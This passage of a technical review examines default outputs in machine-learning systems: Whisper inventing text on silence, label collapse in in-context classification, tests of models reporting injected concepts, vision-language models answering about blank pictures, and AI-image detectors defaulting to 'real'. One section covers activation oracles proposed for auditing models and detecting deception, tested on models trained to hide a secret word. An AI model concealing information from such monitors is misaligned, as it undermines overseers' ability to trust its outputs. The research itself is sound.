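Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference, because 41% of the recording time in the first group had no speech, compared with 15% in the second. Within each group, however, pauses made up only a slightly larger share of segments with invented text than of other segments (42.4% against 40.6% among people with aphasia), so pauses alone predict invented text poorly.

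By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 affected segments still resulted in invented text. Speech recognisers from five other companies produced none on the same segments. This comparison favours the other companies because the researchers had selected segments on which Whisper failed. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a retrained version of Whisper, also produced no harmful invented text on these recordings, but it repeated the same words in a loop on ten of them.

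### Removing the silence or the phrases

The simplest remedy is to remove the parts without speech before running Whisper. Barański and colleagues added sounds before or after 80 short speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly on their own. They detected invented text by looking for known phrases and loops. Using a speech detector called Silero reduced the share of recordings with detected inventions from 21.3% to 0.2%. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken, fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. It can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

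The method itself causes part of the remaining 8.0%, since the original recordings had no errors. A detector can cut off quiet words or let noise through. Wang and colleagues note that Silero correctly classifies only 61% of clips in one collection of environmental sounds, so it could pass almost 40% of such noise on to Whisper. WebRTC, an older detector, reduced inventions only to 12.5%.

Another remedy is to delete known phrases from the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues combined a phrase list with loop removal, which lowered the word error rate to 17.1%, and to 6.5% when they also used Silero. Detected invented text fell to zero, but only because the method deletes what the measure counts. The list also omits "thank you" and "so" because people often say them, which means it misses the most common default output. When *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination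 Space Projection* tested a shorter phrase list on UrbanSound8K, the share of clips with invented text fell only from 76.08% to 75.41%.

Zolkepli compiled a much longer list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On real recordings without a voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list. But roughly a fifth of its outputs on recordings with speech also did, and deleting those would remove words that people may have said.

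### Changing the model

Several groups have instead altered Whisper itself. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of its false transcripts of non-speech audio in the decoder's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use. Three of the 20 heads in each layer mattered most, so the researchers first switched those heads off and then retrained them on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts.

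Aparin and colleagues analyzed the encoder's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then shifted the ten features that best predicted invented text. The presence of these features in the encoder suggests that the decoder's tendencies are not the only cause of invented text.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* describes a change to the decoder's activations that needs no retraining. The researchers compared activations for non-speech clips that did and did not lead to invented text, and found the directions B in which they differed most. They then replaced each activation h with

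h − α(hBᵀ)B

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, this removes the part of h that lies along B. If h is (3, 4) and B is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The change raises Whisper's estimate that there is no speech, so the software discards more transcripts. In a "gated" version, it applies only when that estimate is already at least 0.05.

The table compares these methods on large-v3. "Invented text" is the share of UrbanSound8K clips for which the model produced text, and the word error rate is measured on LibriSpeech, a set of clear audiobook recordings. All figures are percentages.

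| Method | Source | Invented text, before → after | Word error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off three heads | Wang and colleagues | 99.97 → 24.10 | 2.12 → 3.57 |
| Retrain three heads | Wang and colleagues | 99.97 → 15.51 | 2.12 → 2.19 |
| Retrain the whole decoder | Wang and colleagues | 99.97 → 0.01 | 2.12 → 100 |
| Shift features in one layer | Aparin and colleagues | 95.98 → 30.68 | 2.11 → 2.38 |
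| Shift features in two layers | Aparin and colleagues | 95.98 → 19.88 | 2.11 → 3.70 |
| Remove directions, always | *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | 76.08 → 0.87 | 4.06 → 12.95 |
| Remove directions, gated | *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | 76.08 → 2.74 | 4.06 → 6.17 |

The starting values differ for the same model and clips mainly because Wang and colleagues count any output, while the others count only output that passes some version of Whisper's own check. Small differences between methods therefore mean little.

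Retraining three heads seems to offer the best trade-off, but Wang and colleagues chose both the heads and the length of training using results on these same datasets, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Removing directions from every input made the software reject 10.5% of the clear audiobook recordings as containing no speech, compared with 2.9% for the gated version.

Tests in English can also miss errors that shifting features causes in other languages. When Aparin and colleagues shifted features in two layers, the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9% to 60%. As an explanation, they suggest that the autoencoder was never trained on Chinese speech.

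An ordinary speech detector prevents invented text almost as well as gated removal. In the tests of the direction-removing method, a version of Whisper with a built-in detector reduced invented text from 47% to 5.2% on average across three datasets, compared with 4.1% for gated removal. This version rejected none of the audiobook recordings and made fewer word errors than plain Whisper. However, clear read speech is easy to detect, and the detector could lead to more rejected recordings or word errors when speech is faint or interrupted.

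### Teaching Whisper to stay silent

Zolkepli's study of retraining explains why reducing false text on silence keeps making transcription of real speech worse. A model that learns only from non-speech audio with empty transcripts can reduce its errors by outputting less text overall. One existing Malay version of Whisper, whose developers had added such audio to its training data, produced words for only 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3. But when people said one of the common phrases, the Malay version transcribed it correctly only 41.1% of the time.

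To counter this, Zolkepli had speech software read the invented phrases aloud and added 22,845 of these recordings to the training data, with the phrases as their transcripts. "Thank you for watching" was then sometimes the correct transcript, so the model's output had to depend on the sound. Zolkepli retrained large-v3 with and without the recordings at 33 settings. Adding them reduced invented words on real voice-free audio in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the transcription of spoken phrases in 32.

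| Model | Words on voice-free audio | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Retrained without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

Zolkepli considers the model in the last row the best, and the model in the row above used the same settings. This is one of the two pairs in which the spoken phrases made the model produce words on more voice-free clips, so the choice between them depends on whether invented or missing words do more harm. Zolkepli had selected voice-free clips for which large-v3 produced words, so the 99.9% is not an ordinary failure rate. On plain silence, the preferred model reduced the rate from 61.9% to 2.4%, although that test had only 42 clips. Its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%, a loss that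 barely shows in the English tests.

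## Experiments that give language models empty or unreadable content

A general language model can work as a classifier without further training. The user writes a prompt with a few labelled examples, adds a new text, and compares the probabilities the model gives to each label as the next word. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) replaced the new text with "N/A" to find out what such a classifier outputs when there is nothing to classify.

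"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) reports a test in which GPT-3's prompt contained two labeled film reviews, "Subpar acting" (Negative) and "Beautiful film" (Positive), followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%.

If the model had fallen back on the label frequencies in the prompt, it would have given both labels 50%. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 does favour labels that are common in the prompt, which resembles the optimal constant solution, but that two other tendencies distort its predictions. The model favours labels near the end of the prompt. When three quarters of the examples were positive but the last one was negative, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews "Negative". GPT-3 also favours words common in general text. On a balanced set of articles about 14 topics, it chose "book"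 11 times as often as "artist".

To correct for the default, the researchers divide each label's probability by the probability the same label receives for "N/A":

q = Wp, with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹

Here p holds the label probabilities for a real review, p_cf holds those for the content-free input, and the predicted label is the one with the largest value in q. Suppose a review gets 0.55 for "Positive" and 0.45 for "Negative". Division gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the prediction changes to "Negative". With two labels, this is equivalent to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618.

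In their main tests, Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a hidden word, then used the average to correct its predictions on real inputs. This raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The correction can only help if the model's preference for a label on an empty input also affects real inputs, so the gains are good evidence that a default output can reveal a source of errors on real inputs.

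### Why "N/A" is not neutral

The correction assumes that "N/A" has no content. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 24 datasets with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved the average result. On reviews, correcting with "N/A" biased GPT-J towards "positive". Dividing the score for "positive" by too small a number has this effect, so the model had probably scored "N/A" as more negative than a neutral text.

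Random words have a similar problem if they come from the task's own texts. Fei and colleagues drew words at random from a collection of tweets in which hateful and neutral tweets were about equally common. GPT-J gave these scrambled words a probability of 0.95 for "hate", but it gave the two labels about equal probability when the words came from English in general. The scrambled tweets no longer had a message, but their vocabulary still worked as a superficial cue, much as darkness did for the owl detector.

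The researchers measure this effect as

bias = ½ Σ |P(y | random English words) − P(y | random words from the task)|

summed over the labels y. For the tweets it is about 0.45, since the probability of "hate" rises from roughly 0.5 to 0.95 and that of "neutral" falls by the same amount. Where the bias was large, GPT-J rarely did better than random labelling.

Dividing the model's label probabilities by those it gives when the input is scrambled task words removes much of this bias. The table gives GPT-J's average macro-F1 on three tweet datasets (hate, irony and offensive language). Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and counts each label equally.

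| Labelled examples in the prompt | No correction | "N/A" | Random words from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |

Correcting with "N/A" made the results worse in every row, so GPT-J's answer to that one empty input was a poor estimate of its bias on tweets.

Tasks with two texts, such as judging whether a sentence answers a question, cause another difficulty. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that when "N/A" replaces both texts, the language model PaLM 2 tends to treat the identical texts as agreeing. Replacing the texts with random words also failed on this task, perhaps because the model responded to chance relations between the words.

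Zhou and colleagues estimate the bias from real inputs instead of empty ones, by averaging the scores over a batch, and then subtract that average from each score. Suppose four reviews have log-odds of 2.4, 2.0, 0.8 and 0.4 in favour of "Positive", so that all four get that label. Their average is 1.4, and subtracting it leaves 1.0, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.0, which gives two reviews each label. This can add errors when one label really is much more common. If all four reviews were positive, the subtraction would cause two of them to be mislabelled.

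### Label collapse

The preference for one label can override real content. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) calls this label collapse. Guo and Yuan tested two models that write from left to right and three diffusion language models, which start from hidden words and fill them in over several steps. All five have 8 to 9 billion parameters.

The models classified sentences by sentiment or safety, using different pairs of words as labels. For instance, the examples in a prompt might label positive reviews "strong" and negative ones "weak". The table shows how often each model chose the first word of a pair after eight examples, four with each label. The correct share is about 0.5 throughout.

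| Label words | LLaDA | iLLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle / square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| quiet / loud | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| positive / negative | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| safe / unsafe | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| strong / weak | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Every model labeled every sentence "circle", and changing the number or order of the examples made little difference. Since half of the sentences belong to each class, such a model still scores 50%, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from one that guesses at random.

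Guo and Yuan tested where the preference comes from by removing the examples and the sentence, leaving only the place for the answer. The label that each model then favoured was also the one it collapsed to in 28 of 37 cases, when chance would give about half. How common the label words are in ordinary text predicted the direction no better than chance, in 7 of 14 cases.

The exceptions show that an empty prompt does not always predict a model's default. When given a sentence to label but no examples, iLLaDA leaned towards "safe", with a probability of 0.61. After four or more examples, it labelled every sentence "unsafe" in all 51 tested combinations of the number and order of examples.

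A model can respond to the sentence even when it always gives the same label. Among 45 collapsed cases with eight examples, subtracting the batch average restored a balanced mix of labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In those 36, the scores depended on the sentence, but a constant offset kept nearly all of them on the same side of the threshold. The other nine are closer to a pure fallback, because their scores contained no usable information about the sentence once the offset was removed. Correcting with content-free text repaired only 16 of the 45, so the offset on an empty input often differs from the offset on real inputs.

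Automated graders, which are language models that judge other models' answers, can also accept empty answers.

### Guessing an injected concept

Researchers can also change a model's activations directly, without changing the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduced a test of whether a model can report such a change. The researchers record the activations for a prompt about a concept such as bread and subtract those for a neutral prompt. They add the difference, v, to the model's activations h while it processes an unrelated conversation:

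h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models might detect the injection through a mechanism that responds whenever activations differ from what the context would lead one to expect. Such a mechanism could register that something is unusual without identifying it.

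*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, could detect and name injected concepts, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, 4% to 54% of Qwen's coherent answers reported an injection, but only 1% to 14% named the right concept. For Llama, the ranges were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%.

When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 answers). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. "Dog" came second for Qwen and third for Llama. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

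Qwen may have answered "apple" because it tends to produce that word in general. When Lederman and Mahowald asked it to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, but with the wording "Pick a random word", the probability was only 2.4%. Llama gave "apple" just 0.01% when asked to name a word, and gave "Cloud" a higher probability. Its tendency to answer "apple" in the injection test must therefore depend on something else in that test, such as the question or the disturbance itself. The researchers do not determine the cause.

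Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but with only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. Injection also made Qwen more likely to answer "yes" to other questions. At one layer and strength, it answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed with an absurd claim about injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. At that layer, it answered "yes" more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report an injection in another model.

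The absence of false alarms is partly due to another default, the answer "No". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced this answer in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, to a group of internal features that the paper calls gates. The gates promote "No" unless earlier features, which respond to the injection, suppress them. Before its training as an assistant, the model reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. After that training, the false alarms disappeared.

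The default also hides some correct detections. Removing the activation direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers also found that detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms, with naming in later layers. This is consistent with the "apple" answers, since a model could detect the injection with one mechanism and supply a default name with the other.

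### Evidence that the content matters

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, reached a different conclusion with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then showed it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They measured the probability of each number at layer 62 of 64, because much of the signal disappears in the last layers.

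They measured how much the predictions depended on the injected concept by computing the mutual information between the two. It is 0 bits if the prediction is unrelated to the concept, as when the model always gives the same default answer, and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits if the prediction is always right. The result was 1.05 bits with a prompt that explained how a model might detect an injection, and 1.66 bits with the best of 24 prompts.

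But these predictions were also concentrated on two answers. With the explanatory prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.7% of the time when it was injected and "truth" 95.6%, mainly because it favoured those answers regardless of what was injected. Averaged over all nine injected concepts, "programming" received 43.0% of the probability and "truth" 32.1%, whereas an even spread would give each concept 11%. These averages imply that "programming" received about 36% even when the researchers had injected something else, and "truth" about 24%. The model's developers trained it to write code, which may be relevant.

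The best evidence that the model was sensitive to content comes from concepts it did not favour. "Love" got 38.9% when it was the injected concept, about eight times its average of 4.8%. But "bread" got 0.2% whether or not it was the injected concept.

The two studies disagree mainly about what such a result means. Lederman and Mahowald argue that it shows only that the injected pattern still affects the model, not that the model recognises it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The difference in format may explain much of the remaining disagreement. A list of nine concepts rules out "apple" and thousands of other words, so a weak trace of the concept can decide the answer. When the model can answer with any word, the same trace may be too weak to overcome its default answer.

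### Questions about blank pictures

A vision-language model receives a question as well as a picture, so replacing the picture with a black one removes only part of the input. *To See or To Please* did this for 1,000 questions and nine open models, giving 9,000 model-question pairs. It sorted the pairs by two measurements and by the model's response.

The researchers measure how much more probable sentences such as "The image is completely black" become when the picture is black. If the probability per token rises by a factor of less than about 4.5, they conclude that the model has not detected the blank. They also measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the real picture and with the black one. A value of 1 or less means that the picture hardly affects the answer. If both measurements are above their limits, the category depends on whether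 the model answers or refuses.

The first four columns of figures below are percentages of pairs and add up to 100, apart from rounding. The last two give the share of all questions that the model answered with invented content when the picture was black or random noise.

| Model | Blank not registered | Picture hardly matters | Registers the blank but answers | Registers the blank and refuses | Answers, black | Answers, noise |
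|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 98.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 92.7 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0 | 4.7 | 40.1 | 55.2 | 40.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 46.9 | 45.8 | 67.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 5.3 | 14.8 | 71.8 | 8.1 | 91.0 | 52.3 |
| Molmo2-4B | 42.8 | 25.2 | 31.9 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 79.1 |
| All nine models | 5.6 | 18.6 | 28.1 | 47.8 | | |

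The two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% to 98% of pairs. Pixtral detected the blank image but answered anyway in 72% of pairs, and it answered 91% of the questions in total. The models' accuracy on real pictures differs much less, at 75% to 76% for Qwen3-VL and 67% for Pixtral, so ordinary tests reveal little about how differently they handle blank images.

Larger models do not reliably invent fewer answers. In the Llama 3.2 family, the model with 11 billion parameters invented an answer for 45.8% of black pictures, while the one with 90 billion did so for 76.4%. The researchers suspect that Qwen3-VL refuses much more often than Qwen2.5-VL because of a change in the later stages of training, but they could not separate the effect of this change from that of other changes between the two generations.

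How often the models answered also depended on the kind of blank picture. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered four times as often for black as for noise, while the smaller model in the same family answered more often for noise. A pure fallback should not depend on the picture. However, noise contains visible detail, so a model may treat it as a poor photograph instead of a missing one.

The shares in the middle columns are less certain than the response rates. Raising the divergence limit from 0.5 to 2 lowers the share of pairs that register the blank but lead to an answer from 35.8% to 14.7%. An earlier version of the study put this share at 75.9%. It treated a response as invented if the model gave it a higher probability than fixed refusal sentences. A model's own wording is almost always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even when both are refusals, so the test wrongly counted 4,299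 refusals as invented answers.

### A good guess or a default

A model that answers a question about a missing picture may be making a sensible guess. If 95% of the bananas in a training set are yellow, a model that ignores the picture can answer "yellow" to every question about a banana's colour and be right 95% of the time. "Yellow" is the optimal constant solution for that question, and the solution changes with the question.

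*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proves that under the usual cross-entropy loss, the best model that ignores the picture does worse than the best model overall by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, V the picture, Q the question and H the entropy, or remaining uncertainty. If the picture always settles the colour, the second term is zero and the difference for the bananas is 0.29 bits per question. For cars in four equally common colours, it would be 2 bits. The smaller the difference, the less training rewards a model for using the picture.

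The training loss also does not constrain the answer when the picture is missing, because the training data contain no such cases. The paper hypothesizes that the model then answers as if it had received the most likely picture for the question, but the proof does not establish this.

For 46.1% of questions across the paper's ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models gave the right answer without seeing the picture. That figure overstates what any single model can do, since five models have five chances at each question. The benefit of having the picture ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points across subject areas.

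Asadi and colleagues found evidence that the answers models invent about missing pictures are not just deliberate guesses. When they told models that there was no picture and asked them to guess, the models were markedly less accurate than when the questions implied a picture was present. If the models had already been making their best guess, the instruction should have made little difference. But accuracy may also have fallen because the instruction led the models to withhold guesses that would have been right.

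The content of the answers is a better way to tell a good guess from a default. Good guesses should change with the question and match how often each answer is correct, whereas a default should recur even where it is unlikely to be correct. Asadi and colleagues found that descriptions of missing medical pictures were skewed towards disease, which looks like a default if most patients in the relevant setting are healthy. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests instead that pictures often enter training collections because they show something noteworthy. The skew could then be a good guess about the training data, even though it is wrong about patients.

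Comparing a model's answers with and without the picture doesn't show whether it used the picture for an individual question. If it says a banana is "yellow" both times, it may have ignored the picture or it may have identified the color from it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers that seem not to depend on the picture, and treats the label as a proxy.

### Tools that turn activations into text

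Some tools use one language model to describe the activations of another. Default outputs are a particular risk with these tools because users can mistake a generic description for a finding and usually have no other way to read the activations.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers have proposed using such oracles to audit models and detect deception (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026). In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. Each oracle received a model's activations, added to its own in much the same way as an injected concept, and had to name the word. There were 20 possible words and 6,000 trials per oracle.

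When the oracles could write freely, 98% to 100% of their wrong answers contained none of the 20 words. These answers were either empty or made up of generic words such as "secret", "password" or "yes". Many repeated a word from the question. The researchers then scored each of the 20 words directly and chose the most probable one. The last column shows how often this method found the secret when the free answer contained none of the 20 words.

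| Oracle | Right, free answer | Right, choice of 20 words | Generic answers corrected by the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 32% |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The activations had therefore influenced the oracle's probabilities in many cases where it answered only "secret". As with label collapse, a strong preference for a few outputs hid information that was still present. The remedy requires a list of possible answers, which someone searching for an unknown problem does not have.

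The oracles' stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether their answers were right. Gemma-2-9B's oracle almost always gave its confidence as 100 out of 100, although only 22% of its answers were right. Qwen3.6-27B's oracle gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up was a much better guide. In one pair of trials with the secret word "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Agreement still doesn't guard against a strong default, since an oracle that output "secret" all 20 times would score 100%.

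A natural language autoencoder works differently. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, which discourages generic text because the second model cannot tell from it which activation to rebuild. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measure the result as

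FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / σ²

where FVE stands for fraction of variance explained and σ² is the average squared distance of ordinary activations from their mean. If the first model wrote the same description every time, the second could do little better than output the mean, and the score would be close to 0. A high score therefore rules out a single default description for the activations in the test. It does not rule out one for a rare kind of activation, which would barely affect the average.

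## Tests of AI-image detectors on pictures from unfamiliar generators

A detector of AI-made pictures labels each picture "real" or "fake". If it labels every unfamiliar picture "real", it misses the fakes from each new image generator, and if it labels them all "fake", people who took genuine photographs are wrongly accused of faking them. Developers usually train these detectors on photographs and on fakes from one or a few generators, so most fakes the detectors later receive come from generators outside the training set.

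### How one class becomes the leftover class

Suppose that the generator in a training set leaves a faint grid in the fine detail of its pictures, and that photographs contain a noise pattern from the camera sensor. Either property separates the classes, so training could produce either of these invented detectors:

score A = −3 + 6 × (grid)

score B = 3 − 6 × (camera noise)

The logistic function turns each score into the probability of "fake".

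| Picture | Grid | Camera noise | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake from the training generator | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary photograph | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fake from a new generator | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Photograph with the noise smoothed away | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Both detectors classify every training picture correctly, but they have opposite defaults. When a picture has none of the features they learned to detect, detector A labels it "real" and detector B labels it "fake".

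Detector A labels a picture fake when its grid strength exceeds 0.5. Only pictures with the training generator's grid pattern exceed this threshold, so the detector labels drawings, black frames and other generators' fakes as real. More training hardly changes this, because the loss is already down to 0.05 on every example, which leaves little gradient for learning what photographs have in common.

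Balancing the classes does not help either. With equal numbers of real and fake pictures, the optimal constant solution is a 0.50 probability of being fake, so a detector that fell back on it would give the new generator's fake 0.50. Detector A gives it 0.05, the same as an ordinary photograph. A safety classifier that had learned only the marks of known harmful prompts would pass new ones for the same reason.

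### A detector trained on ProGAN

Ojha and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 fakes from ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They tested the detector on images from other GANs, a version of DALL-E, and diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many steps.

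| Generator tested | Real pictures called real | Fakes called fake |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E | 99.6% | 4.9% |

The overall accuracy on latent diffusion was only 51%, because the detector called nearly everything real.

These labels alone do not rule out a fallback with a small offset, and Ojha and colleagues report only accuracies and rankings, not the detector's confidence. But a map of the detector's internal features favours a leftover class. The ProGAN fakes formed a dense cluster, while the diffusion fakes were mixed with the photographs in a looser one.

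A second detector, which classified pictures by their frequency spectra, provides clearer evidence. It was trained on fakes from CycleGAN, which leaves a distinctive grid in the spectra. It detected every fake from CycleGAN and from StarGAN, which leaves a similar grid, but only 0.2% of ProGAN's fakes and none of StyleGAN's.

To address this, Ojha and colleagues used features from CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions rather than to separate real from fake. They left CLIP unchanged, stored its features for the training pictures, and labelled each new picture according to the nine most similar ones. The share of latent diffusion fakes caught rose from 3% to 90%. Across all 19 test sets, the share of all fakes caught rose from 30% to 76%, while the share of real pictures recognised as real fell from 99.5% to 92.6%. When they trained the CLIP network itself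 on the task, it caught only 23% of the fakes, so the architecture did not account for the improvement.

They also gave the original detector the best possible threshold for each test set, which raised its average accuracy from 64.7% to 76.3%, still below the 84.3% of the CLIP method. A bad threshold therefore caused only some of the detector's errors. It can cause a larger share in newer detectors. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that unsupervised recalibration raised the accuracy of one such detector, Effort, from 91.4% to 96.3% on GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators.

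### Compression and size as shortcuts

GenImage's photographs are JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, while its fakes are uncompressed PNG files. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors use this difference. When they compressed the fakes, detectors trained on GenImage classified many more of them as real. Compression might have caused this by destroying the generators' traces, so they also compressed photographs that had never been JPEG files. A detector trained on Midjourney's fakes classified 80.5% of these photographs as real when they were uncompressed, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. Photographs have no generator traces to lose, so the detector must have treated compression as a sign of a real picture. Like detector B, it relied on a trace of the real class, and it labelled about a fifth of the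 photographs without that trace as fake.

Image size was a second shortcut. Each GenImage generator makes pictures of one fixed size. The network resizes all its inputs to 224 by 224 pixels, and this resizing leaves different marks on large and small pictures. After Grommelt and colleagues removed the difference in compression, detectors still tended to do worse on photographs close in size to the fakes they were trained on.

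Training on pictures matched in both compression and size raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy across generators from 71.7% to 82.7%, with less than a quarter of the training examples. The comparison slightly favours the networks trained on matched pictures, because the researchers also compressed the uncompressed test pictures when testing those networks.

Other collections have similar flaws. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined one in which all the sampled photographs shared one set of JPEG settings and all the sampled fakes shared another, so a program could separate them by the file header alone. The photographs in ProGAN's usual training set had previously been compressed in another format, WebP. In *Stay-Positive*, Rajan and Lee (2025) found that a detector trained on that set was much worse at catching WebP-compressed fakes. But this cue cannot explain the default to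 "real" that Ojha and colleagues found, because a lack of WebP traces would push a picture towards "fake".

### Newer detectors and newer generators

A detector described in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026), whose training fakes all came from ProGAN, nearly solves the 2023 test, with an average accuracy of 97.3%. Fakes from recent generators are harder to detect. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on 24 test sets with more than 90 generators. The table gives the area under the curve in per cent, which is the chance that a random fake gets a higher "fake" score than a random real picture, so 50 is no better than guessing. For the last column, they saved the real and fake pictures in 16 combinations of formats and took each detector's worst result.

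| Detector | Standard tests | Pictures from the web | Latest generators | Worst formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP features (Ojha and colleagues) | 76.0 | 49.6 | 43.5 | 34.6 |
| NPR | 72.9 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 13.2 |
| OmniAID | 94.2 | 93.6 | 90.0 | 70.3 |
| SimplicityPrevails | 97.6 | 97.2 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| SaySee (Xu and colleagues) | 99.7 | 98.6 | 96.3 | 94.6 |

NPR's score of 13.2 means that, with an unfavourable choice of formats, it usually ranked real photographs as more likely to be fake than the fake pictures. Swapping the formats of the real and fake pictures changed the results of eight of the ten trained detectors in this test by 5.7 to 35.7 points on average.

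SaySee uses fake pictures only to set its threshold. It takes a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, and subtracts the representation of phrases such as "a real image" from that of phrases such as "an AI-generated image". A picture's score is its position along this direction, minus corrections for format and content that Xu and colleagues measured on real pictures. The simplest pair of phrases reached 95.7 with one recent model but only 55.7 with CLIP. Xu and colleagues suggest that recent models were trained on more AI-made pictures. If so, their training data may have included pictures like those from the "unfamiliar" generators.

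Detectors do much worse on pictures that have circulated on social media. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested existing detectors on 10,866 AI-made pictures that X users had flagged, and on as many real pictures with misleading captions. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of fakes caught fell from 74.7% to 39.3% for a detector called RINE and from 70.7% to 41.7% for another called BFree. False alarms stayed roughly constant, as one would expect if the detectors put new fakes in a leftover "real" class. However, RINE called 31% of the real pictures fake and BFree called 28% fake, so the detectors did not reliably default to "real" on genuine pictures.

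### Counting only evidence of fakery

Rajan and Lee accept "real" as the leftover class and try to make it work properly. The last layer of a typical detector computes

score = Σ wᵢhᵢ + b

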